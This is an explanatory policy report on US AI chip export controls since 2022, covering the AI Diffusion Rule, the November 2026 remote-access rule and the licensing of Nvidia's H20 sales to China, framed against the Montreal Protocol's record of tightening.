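# Reversals in US AI chip export policy since 2025, compared with the Montreal Protocol's record of tightening

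## What do US chip export controls restrict, and who decides?

Export controls are laws and regulations that require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has applied them to AI chips, the processors used to build and run large AI models, with China as the main target. In 2025, the US government abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan for worldwide chip licensing. It also halted and later licensed sales to China of the H20, a chip from the US company Nvidia. It later approved sales of Nvidia's much stronger H200, then tightened the rules again in November 2026.

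The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits ozone-depleting chemicals, has a steadier record than US chip controls. Its limits mostly tightened, under US presidents of both parties. Both policies are supply-side controls, which limit making or selling an input rather than how people use it. Comparing them can help explain durability, which here means how far a control keeps its force and direction when governments, markets and diplomatic aims change.

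### Why exports are a point of control

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and running it consists mostly of multiplying and adding. An AI chip does hundreds of trillions of these operations every second. Developers need that speed for training, which adjusts the weights using vast amounts of data, and for inference, which runs the finished model to answer requests. They also need many chips. The AI company xAI had about 230,000 in its Colossus data centre in June 2025, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

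Few companies can supply chips in such numbers. Nvidia designs the leading chips and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them, using machinery from a handful of firms. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, names ASML of the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron of Japan and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. The United States and its allies restrict sales of the most advanced machinery to China, and US rules bar Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made at TSMC. Chinese firms therefore rely on domestic factories, whose best process, 7-nanometre, is the one TSMC used for Nvidia's A100 in 2020.

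*China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations analysis by Chris McGuire that followed the H200 decision of December 2025, found that chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, would supply only about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, even if Huawei made twice as many as the top estimate. Estimates of Chinese output for 2025 ran from 200,000 finished AI chips (the US Commerce Department) to 400,000 (people familiar with Huawei's plans). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of four to five million. McGuire and the Institute for Progress both oppose looser controls, so their forecasts deserve some caution. McGuire also reports that, despite the controls, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million chip dies, the bare pieces of silicon, for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. But the gap is so wide that it would probably remain even if the estimates were off by a fair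 amount. If Chinese buyers cannot find enough substitutes at home, a limit on exports reduces the country's total computing power rather than merely shifting sales to a rival.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls, gave the official reasons for the chip controls in the rule that began them, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, and to monitor its citizens. It also explained why controls on use had fallen short. Existing limits on what Americans could do for foreign weapons programmes generally applied only when a person knew that the work served a prohibited purpose, and China's policy of joining civilian and military research made that harder to know. A chip's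 specifications, which are listed on its data sheet, are easier for an exporter to check than a buyer's intentions.

### How a control works

BIS draws most of its power over chip exports from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which President Trump signed that August as part of a defence bill. The act authorises a list of controlled items, licence requirements for them and a ban on unlicensed shipments. Congress left the choice of chips, thresholds and destinations to the executive branch.

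BIS controls a chip by describing it in an entry on the Commerce Control List and naming the destinations for which exporters need a licence, which is government permission to ship the item to a given buyer or country. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090. Officials decide licence applications according to a review policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse a licence unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve it. Case-by-case review has no starting presumption, so they judge each application on its facts.

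The review policy can matter as much as the list of controlled chips. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), moved exports of the H200 and weaker chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. The H200 stayed on the list and exporters still needed a licence, but BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default. Much of the effect of a presumption of denial therefore comes from discouraging applications.

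BIS has three instruments for making such changes:

- A published rule changes the regulations for every exporter and appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
- A licence decision settles one company's application and leaves the regulations as they were. Outsiders may hear little about it: as BIS noted in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the law obliges it to withhold certain licensing information unless it finds that release serves the national interest.
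- A letter can tell one firm that it needs a licence for particular items, with no change to the general text. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a power of this kind in the November 2026 rule, under which BIS can impose a licence requirement by informing a party that its items present an unacceptable risk of reaching a restricted data centre.

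BIS often carries out decisions on chips that the White House or another department has made, using powers that Congress granted in broad terms. Other agencies review licence applications alongside BIS. The Trump administration announced its approval of H200 sales on 8 December 2025, more than five weeks before BIS published the rule that put the policy into the regulations. BIS stated in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written and directed the November 2026 rule.

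### Measuring a chip

A threshold needs a number, and the main one is total processing performance (TPP): a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the count of binary digits that the chip uses for each number it multiplies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

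TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The 2 follows the industry convention of counting each step (D = A × B + C) as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually matches the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Multiplying by bit length corrects for chips working faster on shorter numbers. If a chip's TPP differs by bit length, the highest value counts.

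The H20's TPP is 2,368, below one of the BIS thresholds of 2,400. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists the chip's speed as 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 74 MacTOPS, which gives a TPP of 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368. At 8 bits the chip runs twice as fast, at 296 trillion operations per second, so the TPP is the same (296 × 8 = 2,368).

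The same calculation works for the H200, using a speed from the Institute for Progress. It also works for the B200, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, using a speed from *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Chip | Speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 at 16 bits | 2,368 | 4.0 |
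| H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 2,250 at 16 bits | 36,000 | about 8 |

The B200's bandwidth is an estimate based on the B30A, a Blackwell chip that Nvidia planned for China. McGuire says the H200 has 20 percent more bandwidth than the B30A, which puts the B30A at 4 terabytes per second. The B30A has roughly half the performance of a full-size Blackwell.

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second. A language model produces its answer in small pieces, and the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for each piece. The arithmetic on each weight is brief, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. The Institute for Progress explains that this is why bandwidth usually limits inference, while processing power usually limits training. The H20 has about 15 percent of the H200's TPP but 83 percent of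 its bandwidth. A limit on TPP alone will therefore hinder training new models far more than running existing ones.

### The path to January 2025

Before 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, US licensing policy let firms across the chip industry sell a range of products and services in China. The rule of 7 October 2022 required a licence to send listed high-end chips there, with a presumption of denial for most applications. By McGuire's reading, the rule set the threshold at the A100.

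The 2022 entry restricted chips based on both processing power and connection speed. Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide, says the entry covered only chips able to exchange 600 gigabytes or more per second with other chips. This condition made some sense, since training spreads one job over many chips that must keep passing results to each other, but it left chips with slower connections unrestricted. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* recounts that Nvidia cut the connection speed and some of the processing performance of its products and sold China the A800 and H800. By late 2023, Tom's Hardware reported in another article, Chinese developers were training models on the H800 without significant problems.

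BIS responded in October 2023. It dropped connection speed from the entry and adopted TPP together with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. The density measure addressed a workaround that the law firm Baker McKenzie describes, in which a buyer acquires a larger number of small chips that together match one restricted chip. For chips that their makers design or market for data centres, the new lines ran as follows:

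- At a TPP of 4,800 or more, the chip needs a licence whatever its density.
- From 2,400 up to 4,800, it needs one if its density is at least 1.6.
- From 1,600 up to 2,400, it needs one if its density is at least 3.2.

The 2023 rule also applied to dozens of countries besides China, in groups that BIS treats as higher risk. License applications for China, Macau and other destinations under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial, as did applications for companies headquartered there, wherever the chips were going. Applications for the remaining countries in those groups had a presumption of approval.

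Nvidia redesigned again, producing the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 was just under the 2,400 line, so only the density test could still catch it. BIS calculates density by dividing TPP by the area of the whole die, so at the H20's TPP, a chip with more than 740 square millimetres of silicon has a density below 3.2. Switching off part of a large die therefore lowers both TPP and density. Benchmark data reported by Wccftech suggest that Nvidia did this, leaving 78 of the design's 144 processing blocks active.

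SemiAnalysis was surprised at the time that Nvidia had still found a way to ship fast chips to China. It calculated that one of the three new models, the H20, L20 and L2, would run language models over 20 percent faster than the H100, the H200's predecessor, which the rules kept out of China. That model was probably the H20, judging by its memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with the H100's 3.4. Entry 3A090 set no limit on a processor's memory bandwidth, although BIS controlled high-bandwidth memory as a separate product from December 2024. When the outgoing Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule in January 2025, Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China without a licence.

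### Three tests of durability

The chip rules survived the change of president on paper. When the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the Diffusion Rule, the law firm Steptoe pointed out that the earlier chip controls remained in force. But the H200 went from near-certain refusal to case-by-case review while staying on the control list. A control should therefore count as surviving only if officials keep applying it with similar force, and the continued existence of its text is weak evidence that they do.

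Whether US chip controls have consistently tightened depends on what one counts. Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sees a clear long-term trend since October 2022 towards wider controls, "albeit in fits and starts". That fairly describes the rulebook, which has grown, but it fits less well with the strongest chip that Nvidia could hope to sell in China, whose TPP rose from 2,368 to 15,832 between the H20 and the H200. A control that loosens and then tightens may end up close to where it began, but the chips exported in between remain abroad. It is therefore fairer to judge each decision separately by whether it loosened or tightened the controls.

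How hard a limit is to undo depends partly on procedure. An official can grant a licence without publishing anything. A new rule takes drafting and a public notice, though ECRA exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult first. Repealing a statute takes a vote in Congress, and leaving a treaty means breaking with the other parties. The difficulty is also commercial and political, and depends on who has come to rely on the limit. A company that loses sales because of a limit will press for its removal. One that has invested in a substitute for the restricted product may lose money if the limit is removed, so it has a reason to defend it.

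## What was the AI Diffusion Rule, and when did it end?

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required a US licence to send advanced AI chips to any country. BIS published it on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump took office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS never enforced it, but the rule stayed in the regulations for 22 months, until BIS repealed most of it on 19 November 2026.

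### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already required licences to export advanced chips to China and other destinations it considered higher risk. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the requirement worldwide for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more, and for less powerful chips with high performance relative to their area. Nvidia's H200 was far above the 4,800 threshold, and its H20 was below it.

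What the licence requirement meant in practice depended on where the buyer was based:

- Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, kept nearly free access. Companies based there could buy without a licence if they certified, among other things, that they would not pass the chips to companies based outside the group.
- China, Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo stayed under a presumption of denial.
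- Everyone else, about 120 countries by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), had a presumption of approval up to a national cap. Beyond the cap, BIS would refuse.

BIS picked the 18 because their governments had measures against diversion, the passing of chips to forbidden buyers, and because it expected their companies to use AI in ways that served US and allied interests.

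### The caps, and the ways around them

The default national cap was 790 million TPP of installed chips up to the end of 2027, equivalent to about 49,900 H200s at 15,832 TPP each. xAI's Colossus data centre had more than four times that many chips in June 2025. The default was the same for every country in the middle group, so India had the same allowance as Malta. A government could get up to double the default by giving the United States assurances about how it would protect the chips.

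Small orders needed no licence. A buyer outside the arms-embargoed group could receive up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H200s. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, and the buyer had to certify that it was within the limit. Companies with a parent in China could not use this exception.

Larger purchases could go through the validated end-user programme, in which BIS approves a data-centre operator in advance after checking its security and business ties. BIS had opened the programme to data centres in October 2024, and the Diffusion Rule split it in two. Companies from the United States and the 18 partners could apply for universal status, which let them build almost anywhere outside the embargoed countries with a single approval. They could place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside the United States and the partners, and no more than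 7 percent in any one country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

Operators from the middle group could apply for national status, one country at a time, with a cap that rose each quarter until 2027.

| Limit in the Diffusion Rule | TPP | Approximate number of H200s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
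| National cap, to the end of 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| Validated company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Validated company in one country, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |

A validated company's chips did not count against the national cap, and several such companies could operate in the same country. By 2027, one of them could have held more than six times the host country's cap. The cap therefore worked more like a penalty for buying outside the programme than a limit on a country's total computing power. BIS wrote that it wanted the caps to push companies towards meeting the security conditions.

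The rule also covered model weights. BIS required a licence to export the weights of a closed model, meaning one whose developer has not published them, if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. That would take 10,000 H200s about two months at full 8-bit speed. BIS would generally presume denial for exports outside the 18 partners. It did not restrict published models, judging that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published one, because nobody would have reason to steal them. Foreign customers could still use American models over the internet, since the weights stay on the developer's machines.

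### The case for the rule and against it

Earlier chip controls aimed to keep even small numbers of advanced chips out of China. But BIS cited credible reports that some Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. A worldwide licence requirement would let officials see who was buying and attach conditions to sales. BIS saw the greatest danger in the most advanced AI models, which it expected to make it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction and carry out cyberattacks. If a model's weights are stolen, they can also be copied anywhere immediately.

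BIS wanted to limit the spread of AI, not stop it altogether. It accepted that foreign companies would find useful applications that American ones would miss, and that US developers would need some data centres abroad. Training the most advanced models takes very large clusters of chips, so BIS proposed to control large chip purchases and leave modest ones alone. It set the caps for validated companies about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected the leading developers to need. The delay would give governments and developers time to understand each generation of models before the means to build them spread.

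The plan was coherent, but it relied on a forecast. BIS wrote three years of numbers into the regulations for an industry that, by its own account, was multiplying the scale of its largest models every year. If the forecast was too low, the caps would have held foreign companies further behind than BIS intended, and if it was too high, the caps would hardly have constrained them.

According to Morrison Foerster, industry and several US partners and allies protested the rule. It required paperwork for chipmakers' sales to about 120 countries and limited those sales, though many of the countries had no record of supplying China. Buyers that reached a limit might also look for another supplier. That concern was probably more serious for the long run than for 2025, because Huawei could make so few chips.

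Countries in the middle group cared about their rank as well as their supply of chips. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were among the 18 partners. A company could buy chips freely in Germany but would face a cap in neighboring Poland, although both countries belong to NATO and the EU's single market. When the Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025, it argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

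### The announcement of May 2025

The Commerce Department dropped the rule by press release. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes two versions of the release. In a PDF dated 12 May, the department said it had "initiated" a rescission, and in the web page released on 13 May it said it had "announced" one. Only the instruction telling staff not to enforce the rule took effect immediately. Companies would otherwise have had to comply from 15 May.

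The department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". According to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS promised a formal notice of repeal and a replacement rule "in the future" but gave no date.

The rule was easier to drop because BIS had delayed compliance to give companies time to study it and comment, citing ECRA's requirement for predictable regulation. In May 2025, the rule had few defenders because nobody had yet had to follow it. No exporter had reorganised its sales around the caps, and operators had had little time to invest in the new validated status.

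The same press release introduced three guidance documents, which pointed towards tighter control. One warned companies that using advanced Chinese chips, including specific Huawei Ascend models, risked breaking US export controls, with penalties up to imprisonment. US rules can apply to a foreign-made chip if American technology went into making it, so a company that uses a chip made in breach of those rules may be liable too. Another document warned about the consequences of letting Chinese developers use American chips to train or run AI models, and the third described signs that exporters should look for that American chips were being diverted.

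This guidance gave exporters more to worry about but set no new limit on quantities, so it could not replace a system of caps and licences. An exporter could ship as many chips to Poland as a customer wanted, provided it had no reason to suspect that customer.

### Eighteen months on the books

The rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations after enforcement stopped. In January 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed to GAO that the rule would stay there until the department formally repealed it. Exporters who ignored the rule were relying on an announcement, which officials can reverse more easily than a repeal. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

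In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress and lets Congress strike them down through a special procedure. The department argued that it had only taken a first step. GAO accepted this argument for the planned repeal, but on 12 May 2026 it decided that the refusal to enforce was a finished policy that applied to everyone, so the department should have submitted it to Congress. The decision came a year after the announcement, and enforcement did not resume.

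The Diffusion Rule also created uncertainty about an older control, the 2023 licence requirement for sales to Chinese companies' operations abroad, because it moved that requirement to a different section of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, companies asked whether the older requirement still applied (Holland & Knight, 2026). On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that it had remained in force throughout (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026). By then, exporters had been unsure for more than a year about sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad, which were a main reason for having wider controls.

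The rules on renting chips were even less clear. A Chinese company can train a model on an H200 without owning one by paying a data centre in Malaysia to use the chip and sending its data over the internet. The 2023 rule covered exports "for an entity" based in China, but National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that BIS had not specified whether renting counted. Renting appeared to be legal, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. Some of those chips were probably sent on to China, but much of the demand came from data centres that sold computing time to Chinese customers.

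BIS now says that at least some of this business had been illegal since 2023. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS applies the older licence requirement where a Chinese company bought the chips or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS wants companies that broke the requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster considers these claims contestable. Some operators may have misread the law while BIS left it unclear, or BIS may be asking them to report themselves for something that was legal at the time.

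The promised replacement also took a long time. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a regulatory blog, reported that in late February 2026 the White House office that reviews regulations received a final rule from BIS called "AI Action Plan Implementation". The government's published agenda had described a plan to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and issue a simpler framework for exporting American AI technology. The repeal came nine months later, as part of a rule with a different title and emphasis.

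### The November 2026 rule

BIS announced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* in a press release dated 15 November 2026 and filed the rule for public inspection the next day. The rule took effect on 19 November. It repealed the Diffusion Rule's national and company caps, small-order exception and control on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule: an exception for chips on their way through manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of US controls over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. In explaining the repeal, BIS wrote that the old rule "has never been enforced" (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

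The main addition is a licence requirement for chips going to data centres that serve Chinese customers. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre outside the United States that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. There are 22 such countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A foreign company counts if its ultimate parent is in one of them.

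Each H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can provide up to 757 of them without exceeding the limit (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96). If an operator in Japan owns 5,000 H200s and rents 700 to a Chinese company, the total is about 11.1 million TPP, which is allowed. If the customer rents another 100, the total reaches 12.7 million and the operator needs a licence, even though no chips have moved. Splitting the order between sites that share work as one system doesn't avoid the licence requirement, because BIS adds up the computing power of such "linked data centers".

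The old small-order exception allowed 26,900,000 TPP a year, more than twice as much. WilmerHale uses this comparison to argue that the new threshold is low. But the new threshold limits what Chinese companies can rent, while the old exception limited what an ordinary buyer could import without a licence and was not open to Chinese companies. A better test of the new threshold is how much computing it allows. Running continuously at full 8-bit speed, 757 H200s would take more than two years to perform the 10^26 operations at which the Diffusion Rule's control on weights began. The new threshold therefore leaves room for running models and training smaller ones, but rules out frontier-scale training at any one data centre without a licence.

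Exporters and data centres have to find out who their customers are and who owns them. If a data centre can't or won't provide this information, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping, according to National Law Review. This brings back some of the difficulty BIS had avoided by controlling chips based on their specifications, because finding out who ultimately controls a customer's customer takes an investigation.

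BIS made one exception to the data-centre licence, for computing power used only to run commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for shoppers and social media users. The exporter must report the arrangement, and the system must not generate new content. WilmerHale notes that data centres run by American companies get no exemption.

BIS also restored the earlier licence requirements for its higher-risk country groups and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it sees an unusually high risk of diversion there. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to those five countries for any use, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States and the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. BIS can add more countries to the five.

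Data centres already providing significant computing power to the restricted companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence to continue. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

### Can BIS control rented computing power?

ECRA gives the government power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, and over certain high-risk activities of Americans. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia receives none of these goods. It sends instructions and gets results back, and the company that owns the chips may be Malaysian. BIS used to advise that its regulations didn't cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale also point to BIS's earlier support for the Remote Access Security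 Act, a bill that would have granted power over remote access but has not become law. That support suggests BIS thought it needed new legislation to regulate such access.

BIS attaches the control to the hardware. It treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a "transfer (in-country)", which ECRA already covers. On this view, an operator who starts renting too many chips to a Chinese company has transferred them. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", and export law does commonly limit how a buyer may use an exported item.

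The argument is strongest for new shipments. If Nvidia knows when it sells a chip that the data centre will rent it to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS is regulating an export and its intended use. The argument is weaker for chips that an operator already has, because the operator is only selling computing time. It looks weakest for the 90-day deadline. A data centre that keeps serving the same customers in the same way hasn't changed the use of its chips, and WilmerHale finds that the rule does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. The threat to withhold future chips may work anyway, since an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation has a strong reason to cooperate even if a court wouldn't force it to.

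### How much of the old rule came back?

| | Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where exporters need a licence for advanced chips | Worldwide, with exceptions for 18 partners and small orders | Higher-risk country groups and five named countries |
| National and company caps | Yes | No |
| Computing power rented to Chinese companies | Limits aimed at training the largest models | Licence above 12,000,000 TPP |
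| Weights of closed models | Licence from 10^26 operations | No control |

The new rule restores and extends the part of the Diffusion Rule meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) lists restricting China's use of offshore data centres among the Diffusion Rule's aims. But the Diffusion Rule's main limit on renting computing power applied only to access large enough to train a model above the weights threshold, and BIS has now set the limit far lower.

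The rest of the plan is gone, and BIS no longer tries to decide how computing power should spread among countries that are neither close partners nor adversaries. A data centre in Poland can buy any number of chips without a licence if it keeps its Chinese business below the threshold. An American cloud company can put any share of its computing power in Malaysia, subject to monthly reports, whereas the old rule would have limited a validated company to 7 percent. These omissions matter little if the main worry is that China will rent chips it cannot buy, but they matter a good deal to anyone who shared BIS's original concern that the ability to train the most advanced models would spread too widely, or that someone would steal the models' weights.

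BIS also cannot make up for the 18 months without caps. The caps would have counted every licensed chip sent to a middle-group country from January 2025. Without them, operators in Southeast Asia built data centres with Chinese customers in mind. The new rule still lets those operators rent their chips to customers who aren't Chinese.

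## Why were H20 sales to China stopped in April 2025 and licensed by August?

The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, telling the company that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July it promised licences, and in August it granted some while asking for 15 percent of the revenue. Its public reasons for changing course were commercial and diplomatic, and did not address the supercomputer risk. By then the Chinese government was discouraging its companies from buying the chip. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the ten weeks or so before the halt, but by mid-November it had earned only about $50 million under the new licences.

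### The April notice

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, Hong Kong, Macau or any other destination under a US arms embargo. It also needed one to sell the chip to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in those places. In a stock-exchange filing that month, Nvidia (2025) said the government had cited the risk that buyers would use the chips in a supercomputer in China or divert them to one. On 14 April, officials said the requirement would last for "the indefinite future".

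The government stopped the sales by notifying Nvidia, without changing the published thresholds. The H20 had fallen outside those thresholds, which set no limit on memory bandwidth. The notice covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its connection speed to other chips, or a combination of the two. Nvidia therefore could not just reduce the H20's processing power and keep selling it, as it had done with earlier chips.

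The notice became public only when Nvidia disclosed it on 15 April. Senator Elizabeth Warren had already urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to restrict the H20. According to Value the Markets' *Tech shares fall after Nvidia says new US controls on exports*, she was worried by reports that his department had shelved a plan to do so.

Some outside evidence supported the supercomputer concern. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a group that accused Tencent, the Chinese internet company, of installing H20s in a facility used to train a large model. The group thought this very likely broke existing US limits on supercomputers, and that the machine the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its V3 model probably broke them too. These were allegations rather than official findings, but if they were right, the limits on use had failed as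 BIS had feared in 2022, and controlling the chip itself was a reasonable response.

Nvidia first expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on H20 stock and commitments to suppliers. The final charge, in its results of 28 May 2025, was $4.5 billion. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue, but could not ship another $2.5 billion. It sold some of the stock to a customer outside China. Its August 2025 results include about $650 million of H20 sales to that customer and none to China.

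### The promise of licences and the 15 percent

In mid-July, Nvidia announced that the government had assured it that licences would be granted. Lutnick called the H20 only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and argued that the United States benefited when Chinese developers kept using American technology. Officials also linked the decision to trade talks with China over rare earths.

On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, executives said that the government had begun reviewing licence applications in late July and that a few Chinese customers had since received licences, but that Nvidia had not shipped anything under them. Fortune (2025) dates the first licences to July. Nvidia's quarterly report dates them to August and is probably more reliable, since the company held the licences.

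On 11 August, Trump confirmed that he wanted 15 percent of the revenue from H20 sales to China. The same terms applied to the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD, and AIwire (2025) found no other company covered. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that if he was going to allow the sales, he wanted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to "pay us as a country something".

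Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was soon presenting the deal as a model for other companies hoping to sell sensitive technology to China, Fortune reported. But White House spokeswoman Karoline Leavitt said of the deal that the Commerce Department was still ironing out "the legality of it, the mechanics of it", according to Tom's Hardware.

### Did the security case change?

In July, officials agreed to license the same H20 chip they had restricted in April. The government published no finding that Chinese buyers had become less likely to put it in a supercomputer. Neither Lutnick's ranking of the chip nor his hopes for American technology was relevant to that likelihood. Older chips are less useful in a supercomputer than newer ones, but a buyer can make up much of the difference by using more of them.

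The administration can reasonably argue that the August licences continued the April policy, because the April notice required a licence and did not forbid sales outright. On this reading, officials were picking safe customers and attaching conditions. Nvidia said in its November 2025 quarterly report that licences had already come with time limits, financial demands or conditions on installing, maintaining and using the chips. According to AIwire, supporters of the deal argued in August that it would keep the most advanced chips out of China while letting the government see what was shipped.

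The order of events makes this defence harder to accept. Officials promised the licences in mid-July and began reviewing applications in late July. If the review was meant to decide whether each buyer was safe, they could not have known the outcome beforehand. The payment did not improve security either, since a diverted chip is just as useful in a Chinese supercomputer after Nvidia has paid 15 percent on it. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi complained that the deal put a price on security and signalled to China and allies that American principles were negotiable "for the right fee" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

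On the public record, officials' assessment of the risk did not change, but they gave more weight to trade and revenue. They may, however, have had intelligence that they could not publish.

### Should the United States have sold the H20?

The main argument for selling the H20 to China is that it was far behind the chips American companies could buy. Nvidia's B200 has about 15 times the H20's total processing performance. A Chinese developer limited to H20s would need a much larger cluster to train a comparable model, and would pay more for power and networking.

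Supporters also worry that cutting off Nvidia's chips will strengthen Huawei. Programmers tune AI software to a particular maker's chips, so switching is difficult. If Chinese developers have to move to Huawei, they will improve its software, and other customers may then find its chips easier to adopt. In its November report, Nvidia warned that being shut out of China would help its competitors build larger communities of developers and customers, and challenge it worldwide. The mechanism is real, though Nvidia has an obvious interest in warning about it.

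Opponents of the sales point to the H20's memory bandwidth, which probably lets it run language models faster than the banned H100. The extra speed matters most for models that generate long chains of reasoning before answering, because they produce far more text for each request.

How much a ban on the H20 helps Huawei depends on whether Huawei has chips to spare, and it does not seem to have many. Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* describes a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips but was allotted 16,000. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is genuine. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, a ban adds little to its sales in the short run, though assured demand may encourage it to expand.

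The same article reports that Chinese companies increasingly run their models on domestic chips but still train them on Nvidia's. The H20 would therefore compete with Huawei's chips in running models, which is what they do best. That strengthens the case for selling the H20 if Huawei has unsold stock. During a shortage, however, each H20 sold mostly adds to the number of chips in China. Based on the evidence from 2025 and 2026, opponents of the sales had the better short-term argument. The long-term argument about software is harder to judge.

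### Was the 15 percent share legal?

The simplest objection is that ECRA, the statute under which the licences are issued, bars any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration of any application" for a licence (text on GovInfo). Several former officials cited this provision within days of the announcement. Dong, a lawyer who wants opponents to sue the government, argues that a share of licensed sales is plainly such a fee.

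The government could read ECRA's ban more narrowly, as forbidding only charges for handling an application. The 15 percent would fall due later, when Nvidia sold the chips. Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) found no court decision that interprets the ban, so it is hard to predict how a court would rule. Its analysis deals with the later 25 percent charge on the H200, which the government collects as an import tariff under a separate trade law. No such law authorized the H20 share, so the ECRA objection to it is stronger.

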